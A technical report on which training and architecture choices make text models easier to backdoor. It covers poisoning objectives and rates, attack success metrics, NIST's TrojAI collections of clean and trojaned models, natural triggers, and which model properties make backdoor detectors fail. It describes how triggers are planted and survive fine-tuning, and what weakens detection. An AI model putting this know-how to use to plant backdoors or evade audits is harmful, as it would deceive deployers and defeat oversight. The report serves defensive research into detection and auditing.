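# Which training and architecture choices make text models more vulnerable to backdoors

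## What a backdoor is and what it means for a model to be vulnerable

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In a text model, the trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style or a wider context. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so whoever deploys it has little reason to suspect anything. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, then found them easy to plant in text models ranging from small sentiment classifiers to large language models. Developers choose a model's architecture, size and training schedule mostly for accuracy and cost, but these choices may also affect how easily someone can plant a backdoor, how long it survives and whether an auditor can find it.

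### How poisoned examples implant a backdoor

Omar (2023), in *Backdoor Learning for NLP*, describes an experiment in which Azizi and colleagues trained a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted the word "screenplay" into some of the negative reviews in the training data and relabelled those reviews as positive. They then trained BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, on these and the unaltered reviews. The classifier labelled a scathing one-line review negative with 91% confidence. With "screenplay" inserted into the middle of the line, it labelled the same review positive with 95% confidence.

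This takes no unusual training procedure. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its total error over all the examples, and poisoning only adds examples to the total. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write the result as a sum of two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big)\;+\sum_{(x^*,y_t)\in D_p} L\big(f(x^*;\theta),\,y_t\big)$$

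Here θ stands for the weights, L for the error on one example, D_c for the clean examples and D_p for the poisoned ones. Each poisoned example pairs an input containing the trigger, x\*, with the attacker's target label, y_t. The first sum holds the model to the right answers on ordinary text, and the second pushes it towards the target label whenever the trigger appears. If the trigger is rare in the clean data, the two hardly conflict, because almost no clean example penalises the model for following the trigger. That is presumably why attackers typically pick low-frequency triggers, as Cheng and colleagues note. (By that standard "screenplay" is an odd choice for film reviews.)

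Accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore tends to stay the same. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) studied LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. It poisoned four datasets heavily enough that at least 90% of triggered inputs went to the target class, and found no effect on clean inputs. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports a similarly negligible drop in accuracy for BERT and its relative RoBERTa, and concludes that comparing accuracy figures with those of a clean model will not reveal the poisoning. The one exception was on a spam dataset, where the basic version of a "clean-label" attack, in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, needed more than 10,000 of them to work well. With that many, the balance between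 the labels shifted and accuracy dropped.

Errors are not a reliable sign of a backdoor either. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, that a network which consistently misclassifies one category may contain a trojan or may simply be badly trained. Such false alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A model that nobody poisoned can also have natural triggers, which are words or phrases that flip its output because its training data happened to tie them to one answer.

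### Who could implant one

The most obvious attacker is someone who supplies training data. Few builders write their own training examples, and nobody can read through a whole dataset scraped from the web. If a supplier poisons the data, the builder implants the backdoor without knowing it by training the model as usual.

A supplier of pre-trained models has more control. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats this as a separate threat from poisoned data. Here the attacker releases weights that already contain the backdoor, and the danger is that it survives when the customer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a specific task) on clean data. The attacker usually doesn't know what data or settings the customer will use, so the backdoor has to survive whatever the customer chooses.

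A builder may also get an adapter from an outside supplier. A LoRA adapter is a set of low-rank weight updates that a builder trains in place of the whole model, and the file is small enough to share easily. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of them, and users often merge one into a base model after a quick check at most. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a hidden backdoor is hard to spot by inspecting an adapter's weights. Employees with access to data or weights could also plant a backdoor in any of these ways.

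Reese and colleagues write that most publicly disclosed backdoor cases are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts, and that running the programme's detectors on models from public repositories has turned up no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. So the evidence about which designs are vulnerable comes almost entirely from backdoors that researchers planted themselves.

### Measuring the poison and its effect

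The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, and the poison count is the number of them. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019), an early text study, used between 50 and 500 poisoned samples, which made up 0.5% to 5% of the training data and imply a training set of about 10,000. In a training set of a million, 500 poisoned samples would be a rate of 0.05%. Anyone comparing models trained on different amounts of data has to say whether they held the rate or the count fixed, especially in pre-training, where the amounts differ most.

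Even the poisoning rate has more than one definition. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) defines it as the poisoned share of the training set, as this report does, while the keyword-identification study divides the number of poisoned samples by the number of clean ones. The difference is trivial at 1%, but when there are as many poisoned samples as clean ones, the first definition gives 50% and the second gives 100%.

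The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. *Strategic Sample Selection* counts only test inputs whose true label is not the target, because even a model with no backdoor gives the target label to many inputs that belong to that class. Suppose such a model has two classes, labels 90% of each class correctly and ignores the trigger. On a balanced test set, its ASR is 10% if only inputs from the other class are counted, but 50% if all inputs are. For models that write text, ASR also depends on whether the output must match the attacker's answer exactly or only contain it.

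Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. Omar warns that this figure can hide poor performance on a small class. Clean accuracy also has no direct equivalent for a general-purpose language model, so Reese and colleagues used the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, instead.

### Why a backdoored model needs a clean twin

A high attack success rate (ASR) does not by itself show that the poisoning had an effect. Testing this requires comparing it with the ASR of a clean reference model, built with a comparable recipe but without poisoned examples. When the recipe is identical apart from the poison, the reference is called a clean twin, and the useful number is the difference between the two models' ASRs.

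Suppose a backdoored sentiment classifier gives the target output on 62% of triggered inputs, which is its attack success rate (ASR). Its clean twin, which has never seen the trigger paired with the wrong label, gives the same output on 9% of them through ordinary mistakes. The poisoning accounts for 62 − 9 = 53 percentage points. If the clean twin had scored 40%, the ASR would still be 62%, but the poisoning would account for only 22 points.

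If the test set has 300 triggered inputs, the number that the 2019 LSTM study used for each trigger sentence, the 53 percent has a sampling error of roughly six points either way. Retraining with a different random seed can also change both figures, so it is better to train several twins than just one.

The second case is plausible. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compares clean and poisoned versions of the same models on the same triggered test sets. Some triggers were rare words, and others were a sentence structure or literary style, which the attacker applies by paraphrasing the whole input.

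| Trigger | Task and model | Clean ASR (%) | Poisoned ASR (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Sentiment, BERT | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 |
| Sentence structure | Sentiment, BERT | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 |
| Sentence structure | Sentiment, LSTM | 47.59 | 93.08 | 45.49 |
| Poetic style | Sentiment, BERT | 79.45 | 93.35 | 13.90 |
| Poetic style | Hate speech, BERT | 88.55 | 90.04 | 1.49 |

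All five poisoned models have a high ASR, but in the last row the poisoning added almost nothing to it. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the paraphrasing, which sometimes changes a sentence's meaning so that the "wrong" label becomes correct, and sometimes produces text so unlike the training data that any model would have trouble classifying it.

In the two sentence-structure rows, BERT and the LSTM differ by about 5 points in raw ASR. Subtracting the clean models' scores widens the gap to 27 points. But the clean LSTM already scores 47.59%, so poisoning could add only about 52 points. Poisoning achieved about 87% of the possible increase for the LSTM and about 98% for BERT, so BERT still looks easier to backdoor here, though by less than the 27-point gap suggests. These results cover only one task and one trigger, which is too little evidence to rank architectures.

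Shen and colleagues define their metric as the absolute value of the difference between the poisoned model's score and the clean model's. A signed difference is safer, because with an absolute value, an attack would count as successful even if the poisoned model scored below the clean one.

### The choices that a builder makes

Some choices concern the model itself, namely its encoder, classifier head and size. The encoder is a network that turns text into vectors of numbers. Builders usually use one that somebody else has pre-trained, such as BERT or the smaller DistilBERT. The classifier head is a small set of layers on top of the encoder that turns those vectors into a label. Size is usually measured by parameter count, the number of adjustable weights in the model.

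Other choices govern training. The number of epochs is how many times the model goes through the training data, and so how many times it trains on each poisoned example. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update, and the batch size is how many examples the model processes before each update. Dropout switches off a random part of the network during training to keep the model from relying too heavily on a few units. Weight decay shrinks the weights towards zero throughout training. The builder also chooses whether to update every weight (full fine-tuning) or to freeze the original weights and train an adapter, whose rank sets its capacity.

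These choices are hard to study one at a time because they depend on each other. A learning rate that suits BERT may not suit an LSTM, so a comparison that uses it for both partly measures the effect of the learning rate. Omar complains that much of the backdoor literature neglects this, and argues that researchers should tune each architecture properly before comparing them and repeat the comparison on different splits of the data. That seems right, though tuning for clean accuracy will not hold the strength of the backdoor constant.

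### Susceptibility, persistence and detectability

"Vulnerable" can mean at least three things, and they need different measurements.

Susceptibility is how easily a model acquires a backdoor. It is measured by the attack success rate (ASR) the model reaches for a given amount of poison, ideally after subtracting the ASR of an otherwise identical model trained without poison. Differences in susceptibility are hard to see in experiments that use a lot of poison, because every model's ASR ends up near 100%.

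Persistence is how much of the attack success rate (ASR) remains after later training on clean data. If the ASR falls from 90% to 45%, half of it has persisted. This is the outcome that matters most to someone who downloads a pre-trained model and fine-tunes it.

Detectability is how reliably a detector distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones. It is usually measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. Because the score depends on both the detector and the set of models tested, detectability is not a property of a single model.

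A finding about one of these outcomes does not carry over to the others. For example, *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on clean data removes an existing backdoor more thoroughly than training a LoRA adapter does. This result is about persistence and does not show whether a backdoor is easier to plant through an adapter.

Starting from a public pre-trained model exposes the builder to any backdoor the supplier left in it, a risk that training from scratch on trusted data would avoid. But it can also make backdoors easier to detect, depending on the detection method. Reese and colleagues explain that models fine-tuned from one source stay close to it, so a detector can subtract the original weights and look for oddities in the difference. The weights of models trained from scratch vary much more, which makes them harder to analyze. But they also report that trigger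 inversion, which searches for an input that would activate the backdoor, worked better on models trained from scratch.

A choice that weakens a backdoor could also make it harder to find. Reese and colleagues tested four detectors on a dozen models with weaker backdoors. The same detectors had ranked a set of large language models perfectly when every planted trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On the weaker backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. The effect is not universal, since the same kind of test on question-answering models lowered the typical detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05. Still, a builder who halved the attack success rate by changing the training recipe could not assume that the remaining backdoor would be as easy to detect.

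## How reference sets of clean and backdoored models are built

To test a detector, researchers train a set of models, some clean and some backdoored, and record which ones they poisoned. If the models also differ in encoder, dropout or training data, comparing them may show which of these choices affect vulnerability to backdoors. But researchers usually discard models whose backdoors failed, so the comparison covers only the models they kept.

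The largest collection comes from TrojAI, which the US agency IARPA (Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity) set up to protect organisations that get their models from others. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, with about 3.3 terabytes of weights. They range from networks of a few layers to language models with up to nine billion parameters. Most of the models in the collection work on something other than text, such as images, malware or simulated robots. The text rounds contain 6,882 models, and the large-language-model rounds contain 194.

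| Round | Task | Training | Test | Holdout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Sentiment | 1,656 | 504 | 504 | 2,664 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment | 48 | 480 | 480 | 1,008 |
| May 2021 | Finding names in text | 192 | 384 | 384 | 960 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 120 | 360 | 360 | 840 |
| January 2022 | Summarisation | 210 | 420 | 420 | 1,050 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 120 | 240 | – | 360 |
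| April 2024 | Language model, pre-trained | 12 | 12 | – | 24 |
| October 2024 | Language model, instruction-following | 11 | 136 | – | 147 |
| October 2024 | Language model, backdoor removal | 2 | 21 | – | 23 |

The language models make up 1% of the collection but take up a quarter of its storage, so cost probably explains why there are so few. Sets this small give coarse detector scores. If half of the 12 test models in the April 2024 round are backdoored, there are only 36 pairs of one clean and one backdoored model, and each pair a detector ranks wrongly lowers its ROC-AUC by almost 0.03.

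### One round, step by step

The April 2021 sentiment round shows how the programme built a set. It was built much like the March round but, according to TrojAI's announcement, with slightly different source data and a larger pool of architectures. The settings below are from the March round. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the programme's tests, published them in detail in *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021*.

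The task was to label a review positive or negative. The text came from IMDB film reviews and from Amazon reviews of ten kinds of product, including groceries and musical instruments. NIST counted Amazon reviews with four or five stars as positive and those with one or two as negative, and dropped those with three.

Each model had a public pre-trained encoder (BERT, DistilBERT or GPT-2) and a newly trained classifier head. The encoder splits a review into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a vector for each. NIST kept one vector to summarise the whole review, the first for BERT (768 numbers) and the last for GPT-2. Training never changed the encoder, so the entire backdoor had to be in the head, as NIST points out.

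The head was a two-layer LSTM or GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), followed by a linear layer that produced the label. Both kinds of network normally process a sequence one step at a time, but here the sequence had a length of one because the encoder had already reduced the review to a single vector. The LSTMs in this set are quite different from those in the 2019 study, which processed the words themselves. Comparing the LSTM and GRU heads would therefore reveal little about how such networks learn a trigger from text.

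NIST then varied the training settings. It set dropout to 10%, 25% or 50%, and gave some models adversarial training, which shifts the encoder's vector in the direction that most increases the error and trains the head to give the right output anyway. NIST used two methods of adversarial training, each at several strengths. Three encoders, two heads, three dropout rates and 25 options for adversarial training (including none) allowed 450 combinations, not counting the different data sets and triggers.

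NIST used early stopping, which ends training once a model stops improving, so the number of epochs was a result of each run rather than a setting chosen in advance. If a detector does worse on models that trained for longer, the cause could be the extra epochs or whatever made those models slow to converge.

For the poisoned half, the trigger was a character, a word such as "cromulent" or a short phrase. To make sure that each trigger was neutral, NIST first used 100 clean models to compare the sentiment of IMDB reviews with and without it. It then poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the reviews in the relevant class. If the two classes were equally large and only one contained poison, the poisoning rate, defined earlier as a share of the whole training set, was 2.5%, 5% or 10%.

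Some models had two triggers, each changing the label from one class to another. Others had a trigger that worked only in one half of the text, or only in reviews from one class. The same words had no effect on the label anywhere else, so the model had to learn when to respond to them.

NIST selected only trained models with an accuracy of at least 80%, and each trigger had to work at least 95% of the time.

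NIST split the models into training, test and holdout sets. Contractor teams could download the training set to develop their detectors, but NIST withheld the test set until after the round closed. The teams submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran on machines with no internet access. Because a team could submit roughly every 12 hours, it could still improve its score on the test set by trial and error. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST used the holdout set to reveal this kind of overfitting.

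The public training set shrank from 1,656 models in March to 48 in April. Reese and colleagues say that the programme reduced these sets to encourage detectors that would generalise. Half of the 48 were poisoned, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2021). NIST also published a second April training set of 96 models, which the total of 19,264 leaves out. The final report's analysis of detectors gives the April round 504 models, but its list of data sets has 480 in the test set. The 504 may be a slip, since it is the size of March's test set.

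Each model came with a record of its settings and training progress. Researchers need these records to relate a detector's mistakes to how the models were built.

### What the clean models are for

A detector usually gives each model a score, which is hard to interpret without knowing the scores of clean models of the same kind. A weight large enough to be suspicious in one architecture may be ordinary in another. A team can also use clean models to set the threshold above which its detector raises an alarm. In its official tests, TrojAI required that detectors could be retrained on a new population of similar models, so that they would remain useful after the programme.

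Clean models are also used to measure how often a detector raises a false alarm. Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. In a test set like April's, with 240 of each, it would flag 216 backdoored models and 24 clean ones, so nine out of ten alarms would be right. Among 10,000 models on a public hub where only one in 1,000 had a backdoor, the same detector would flag 9 backdoored models and 999 clean ones. Its ROC-AUC would be the same in both cases because ROC-AUC does not depend on how common backdoors are. An auditor should therefore check the false-alarm rate separately.

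Ordinary mistakes and adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone crafts after training to make a model fail, can both be mistaken for backdoors. Reese and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the models accurate and reasonably robust. The teams still had to build filters to remove false alarms, many of which were misclassifications. A carelessly trained model from the internet would probably make more such mistakes and so cause more false alarms.

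The third use, which a clean twin serves, is to show how often an unpoisoned model gives the attacker's output. NIST's check on 100 clean models measures this for the triggers as a group. But for the March round, NIST describes a common set of possible settings and does not mention a clean twin for each poisoned model, so subtracting a clean model's ASR from a poisoned model's is not straightforward.

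Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2023), in *TrojanedCM*, released a much smaller collection in which the clean and backdoored models are more closely matched. It contains 72 models that work on computer code. They fine-tuned public pre-trained models, with 60 million to 770 million parameters, on clean and poisoned versions of the same data, poisoning 2% to 5% of the examples in the poisoned versions. The tasks were to find security flaws, recognise duplicate code and write code from a description. The number of models is consistent with nine pre-trained models, each fine-tuned once on clean data and once for every attack on a task. This allows a direct comparison within each architecture, but one run per combination is not enough to distinguish a real difference from random variation between seeds.

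### Natural triggers

In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) looked for natural triggers in 54 clean models downloaded from trusted sources. They used optimisation to search for triggers of the same form as those in 20 known kinds of backdoor attack. They found 315, with at least one in every model. These totals combine image and text models.

Their clearest text example is a sentiment classifier from a popular public code repository. Adding the single word "tomatoes" made it misclassify 90% of the test reviews from IMDB and the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Their example of a trigger that turns negative reviews positive is the phrase "compelling refreshing refreshing". These natural triggers are shorter than the two planted ones printed for comparison, which are film titles of six and eight words. It is less surprising that a sentiment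 model responds to "compelling" and "refreshing" than to "tomatoes", because the first two are praise and "tomatoes" is neutral to a human reader.

A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made VGG16, a standard image classifier, assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to one wrong class. Tao and colleagues compare it with a planted patch that covered 4.6%.

Tao and colleagues attribute natural triggers mainly to the composition of the training data, with architecture and training procedure also contributing. If so, some choices that might make a model easier to backdoor could also give it triggers that nobody planted. The 90% ASR for "tomatoes" should not be read as typical of clean models, because Tao and colleagues searched for the words that worked best on a particular model. NIST fixed its triggers first and then confirmed that they had little effect on clean models, so both results can be true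 of the same model.

Natural triggers are a particular problem for trigger inversion, because the search may find one in a model nobody poisoned. The result counts as a false alarm, even though an attacker could exploit that trigger too. Reese and colleagues similarly say that natural triggers make the distinction between a flawed model and a maliciously altered one less clear.

### Populations from scratch and from a shared source

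Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI trained models from scratch whenever it could, because models fine-tuned from the same source resemble each other, which helps detectors that analyse weights. The object-detection rounds were among the first to start from public pre-trained models. All the large-language-model rounds did so too, because training such models from scratch would have cost too much.

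The March sentiment models fall in between because they share a few frozen encoders, but each has its own newly trained head. A detector can ignore the encoder, which is the same in clean and poisoned models, and focus on the much smaller head. If the builders had also fine-tuned the encoder, the backdoor could have spread through all its layers. Results on frozen encoders may therefore not apply to the more common practice of fine-tuning the whole model.

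Reese and colleagues describe training from scratch as the more challenging and realistic test. It is certainly harder for weight-based detectors, but whether it is more realistic depends on the threat. One threat the programme considered was an attacker who downloads a public model, adds a backdoor by fine-tuning and uploads the result under a similar name. A set of fine-tuned models represents this case better, at least if the auditor can identify the original model and compare the uploaded one with it.

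How the makers teach the trigger can matter just as much. In the April 2024 language-model round, the fine-tuning data paired fixed trigger phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", with fixed responses. The trained model would complete that phrase when given only "mercury", because those words had appeared together so often in the training data. This made the backdoor very easy to find. The programme later trained models to answer a question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for a made-up product, and these models also produced advertisements that were not in the training data. Comparing detectors' scores on the two kinds of backdoor would therefore not separate the effect of the model from that of the poisoning method.

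All the text triggers were words, phrases or characters inserted into the input. Reese and colleagues did not try triggers that change the style of a whole text, like those in Shen and colleagues' comparison, so these sets provide no evidence about style triggers.

### What the selection removes

TrojAI trained many more models than it released for its tests. Reese and colleagues list 28,235 leftover models, of which 17,960 come from text rounds. The March sentiment round accounts for 15,464 of these, nearly six times as many as it released, and the April round accounts for 2,106.

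According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, some of the leftover models were extras, while others missed the required accuracy or attack success rate or were left out for other reasons. The totals do not separate these groups, so dividing the number of leftover models by the number trained does not give the rate at which backdoors failed.

A study of susceptibility, however, needs the failed runs. Suppose a team tries two training recipes 100 times each with the same amount of poison, and the first produces a working backdoor 95 times and the second 20 times. If the team then releases 20 models from each, all with an ASR above 95%, the two recipes look equally vulnerable because the 85 failed runs that would distinguish them are missing.

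Some evidence suggests that whether a backdoor takes hold depends on the training recipe. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, trained a large set of backdoored classifiers on images of handwritten digits and found that the type of trigger, the batch size and the share of poisoned data all affected whether the attack succeeded. Discarding models whose backdoors failed can therefore remove some training recipes from a reference set more often than others. Because these were image models, the result does not show which batch size is safer for text.

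The selection can also distort findings about detectability. Suppose models with high dropout learn a backdoor only if at least a fifth of the class is poisoned, while models with low dropout need only a twentieth. After filtering, the remaining high-dropout models will have higher poisoning rates on average. If detectors then catch their backdoors more often, the extra poison may be the reason, even if dropout itself has no effect. An analyst could correct for this by comparing only models with the same poisoning rate, but few high-dropout models may remain at the lower rates.

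Other collections also filter out some backdoored models. *Odyssey* (2020), a set of 3,460 image models, excluded those whose accuracy was not close to a clean model's (for example, within 2%). This removes models whose normal performance was damaged by the backdoor, but a builder would want to know which designs are prone to that damage. Before training their final set, Hussain and colleagues dropped one poisoning method for two of their three tasks because it gave a much lower ASR. The method put the trigger into examples from both classes and reversed their labels. Dropping it is sensible if the purpose is to supply detectors with working backdoors, but it means the collection contains few weak ones.

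TrojAI's leftover models and their metadata are public. If the records show why each model was left out and include every failed run, someone could exclude the models that were merely surplus and estimate how often each recipe failed. NIST warns that the leftover models may be poorly trained and advises users to check the metadata first, but this estimate would need to include the poorly trained models.

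### When the clean models are poisoned

All of this depends on correct labels. Many labels in the March 2021 round were wrong because an error while NIST was packaging the models left triggers in some that it had labelled clean. NIST's list of corrections contains 158 models in the training set, 47 in the test set and 38 in the holdout set. If half of each set was labelled clean, these 243 models were 18% of those labelled clean.

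Such errors limit the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose 47 of the 252 "clean" test models contain a working backdoor, and the detector cannot tell them from the models labelled poisoned. It would always rank a poisoned model above a truly clean one, but above a contaminated one only half the time. Its ROC-AUC would be about 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.5, or 0.91, and its correct alarms on the contaminated models would count as false. Using the faulty training labels would also teach a detector to overlook some backdoors.

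Reese and colleagues left the March round out of their analysis of what makes detectors fail, partly because of the contamination and partly because the teams had solved it immediately. NIST advises researchers to ignore the March data and use the April set instead. Doing so removes 2,664 of the 6,882 models in the text rounds and leaves 4,218.

The opposite error has also happened, on a smaller scale. In an early image round, a bug in the code that inserted triggers produced four models that NIST had labelled poisoned but that contained no trigger. Running every model, clean or poisoned, on the triggers used in the set and comparing its ASR with its label would probably catch both kinds of mistake.

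## Which model properties make detectors fail

TrojAI recorded the training settings of every model and the score each submitted detector gave it. NIST analysts used these records to find which model properties make detectors fail, and Reese and colleagues published the results in the programme's final report. They conclude that detectors often cope with a change of architecture or source data but are sensitive to training settings such as the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate. The results for text models show almost the reverse. Among the builder's choices, the clearest differences are between encoders, while the effects of training settings are mostly small and change direction from one round to the next.

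### How the analysis works

The analysts first plotted detectors' errors against one property at a time, but such plots can miss properties that matter only in combination. They then tried a method based on the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, which required them to choose two cut-offs by judgement. They finally settled on decision trees, but could not replicate the eigenvector method's findings with them.

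The analysts used only detectors that worked reasonably well. By default, a detector needed a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85, an average cross-entropy below 0.5, and scores for more than half of the models. (Cross-entropy measures how far a detector's probabilities are from the truth and penalises confident mistakes most. A detector that always answers 50% gets about 0.69.) They left out models that the contractor teams could have seen while developing their detectors. They also dropped properties that were the same for every model or different for every model, and many that were highly correlated with another property.

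For each remaining detector, the analysts fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a model, such as whether it uses DistilBERT or was trained for at least 94 epochs. The answers lead to a prediction of whether the detector classifies that model correctly. The tree is a simplified stand-in for the detector, and the analysts measured how much each property contributes to the tree's predictions.

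### Shapley values

They used Shapley values for this, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. They treated the model's properties as the players.

Suppose a tree expects a detector to be right on 88% of all models. For models that use DistilBERT it expects 82%, for models that trained for many epochs 80%, and for models with both properties 70%. How much of the 18-point drop is due to DistilBERT depends on which property comes first. Starting with the encoder takes the expectation from 88% to 82%, a drop of 6 points. Starting with the epochs leaves the encoder to account for the drop from 80% to 70%, which is 10 points. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

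$$\phi_{\text{encoder}}=\tfrac12(82-88)+\tfrac12(70-80)=-8$$

$$\phi_{\text{epochs}}=\tfrac12(80-88)+\tfrac12(70-82)=-10$$

The two values add up to the full drop of 18 points. With n properties, the calculation averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here N is the set of all properties, S is any subset of N that excludes property i, and v(S) is the tree's expected output given only the properties in S.

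Each model gets its own Shapley value for each property. The analysts averaged the absolute values across models to get the property's sensitivity. If the encoder lowered the expectation by 8 points for one model and raised it by 6 for another, its sensitivity would be 7 points, or 0.07. They interpreted this as the approximate shift in the detector's accuracy. Because sensitivity doesn't show whether a property raises or lowers accuracy, they also compared the detectors' actual accuracy on models with and without a property, or above and below a cut-off.

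The method has trouble separating correlated properties. If all the DistilBERT models in a set, and no others, were trained for many epochs, a tree would need to split on only one of the two properties. The other would get a value of zero, even if it was the real cause.

### The five text rounds

| Round | Task | Detectors (teams) | Mean ROC-AUC | Test models | Properties kept | Tree F1 (%) | Top-ranked property (sensitivity) |
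|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Sentiment | 8 (3) | 0.907 | 504 | 18 of 43 | 95 | Epochs (0.093) |
| May 2021 | Finding names | 16 (2) | 0.896 | 384 | 23 of 106 | 96 | One type of trigger word (0.122) |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 11 (3) | 0.884 | 360 | 24 of 44 | 96 | F1 on clean test data (0.080) |
| January 2022 | All three tasks above | 25 (4) | 0.880 | 420 | 37 of 76 | 97 | Phrase trigger in name-finding (0.055) |
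| August 2023 | Question answering | 10 (3) | 0.935 | 240 | 25 of 42 | 98 | Training loss (0.108) |

Two of these numbers are uncertain. The April count of 504 test models may be a mistake for 480, and Reese and colleagues mention 11 detectors for August 2023 but list only 10 by team. For September 2021, the analysts lowered the required ROC-AUC to 0.8. They skipped the contaminated March 2021 round and the two language-model detection rounds, one because it had too few models and the other because it had no good detectors.

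The final report lists the January 2022 round under "Summarization", but none of the round's models summarises text. *Round9 is Live on the Leaderboard* (TrojAI, 2022) called it a "summary round" because it brought back the tasks from the earlier rounds.

The F1 score combines the share of a tree's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Reese and colleagues treat the high scores as a reason for relative confidence in the results. But they set no limit on the depth of the trees and appear to have calculated the scores on data that included each tree's training examples, so a tree could score well by memorising individual models. The baseline score is also high because good detectors are usually right. In April 2021, the selected detectors were right about 88.5% of the time. If a correct classification counts as the positive class, a tree that always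 predicted a correct classification would have an F1 score of 94%, just a point below the real trees. In the other rounds, the gap is roughly four to seven points.

### Which part of the model counts as its architecture

Reese and colleagues report that architecture shifted detection accuracy by no more than 2% in three of the five rounds (April 2021, September 2021 and January 2022). In the April round, "model architecture" almost certainly means only the classifier head, because the analysis treats the DistilBERT encoder as a separate property. The April result therefore suggests that the choice of head made little difference to these detectors, but it doesn't show whether the much larger encoder did.

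The encoder may have affected detection accuracy. In April, detectors classified 84.8% of the DistilBERT models correctly, compared with 89.7% of the rest. In May, they classified 78.3% of the models that used BERT correctly, compared with 86.8% of the others. Reese and colleagues do not explain the DistilBERT result and call for further investigation.

The September analysis has no separate entry for the encoder, so "architecture" probably means the whole network there. It certainly does in January 2022, because NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022* lists three complete pre-trained models: RoBERTa, ELECTRA-small and DistilBERT. These two rounds are better evidence that architecture makes little difference, although another property may have hidden its effect in January.

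In the August 2023 results, by contrast, detectors were right on only 74.1% of models built on TinyRoBERTa but on 87.7% of models built on the other two encoders combined. They were right on 93.8% of models built on MobileBERT but on 77.9% of models built on the other two. The printed counts imply about 82% for the third encoder, so the gap between the easiest encoder and the hardest is almost 20 points. TinyRoBERTa and MobileBERT are both compact versions of larger models, so small size alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

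### How many models the results rest on

The "model counts" in the analysis are much larger than the test sets, apparently because they count each pair of detector and model. The August 2023 counts total 2,400, exactly the number of pairs for ten detectors and 240 models. The May counts total 6,142, two short of the 6,144 pairs for 16 detectors and 384 models. April fits less well, with 2,498 counted out of 3,840 or 4,032 possible pairs, depending on which test set size is right. The April count may be lower because some detectors skipped some models.

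The printed margins of error treat all these pairs as independent. In April, for example, the 606 results on DistilBERT models had an accuracy of 84.82%, and the usual formula for a 95% interval gives

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8482\times0.1518}{606}}\approx0.0286$$

or 2.86 percentage points, exactly the margin in the report. But several detectors may fail on the same difficult model, especially if they come from the same team, as 14 of the 16 did in May. In the extreme case, all the detectors in a round would succeed and fail on the same models. The second detector would then add no information about the models, and the true margin would be larger by the square root of the number of detectors, or about 3.2 times larger with ten.

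The next table shows the margin for each difference under both assumptions. The correct margin should lie between the two values. A negative difference means that models with the property were harder to classify.

| Round | Property | With (%) | Without (%) | Difference (points) | Margin if results are independent | Margin if detectors always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | DistilBERT | 84.8 | 89.7 | −4.9 | ±3.2 | ±9.0 |
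| May 2021 | BERT | 78.3 | 86.8 | −8.5 | ±2.3 | ±9.1 |
| August 2023 | TinyRoBERTa | 74.1 | 87.7 | −13.6 | ±3.4 | ±10.9 |
| August 2023 | MobileBERT | 93.8 | 77.9 | +15.9 | ±2.6 | ±8.3 |
| April 2021 | 94 epochs or more | 81.4 | 89.4 | −8.0 | ±4.7 | ±13.4 |
| January 2022 | 26 epochs or more | 97.3 | 83.6 | +13.7 | ±3.7 | Only 3 models |
| May 2021 | Larger batch size | 86.1 | 83.2 | +2.9 | ±1.8 | ±7.2 |
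| January 2022 | Batch size 32 or more | 82.8 | 85.4 | −2.7 | ±1.5 | ±7.3 |
| August 2023 | Batch size 24 or more | 84.8 | 80.8 | +3.9 | ±3.1 | ±9.8 |
| January 2022 | Learning rate 0.00003 or more | 86.0 | 82.8 | +3.2 | ±1.5 | ±7.7 |
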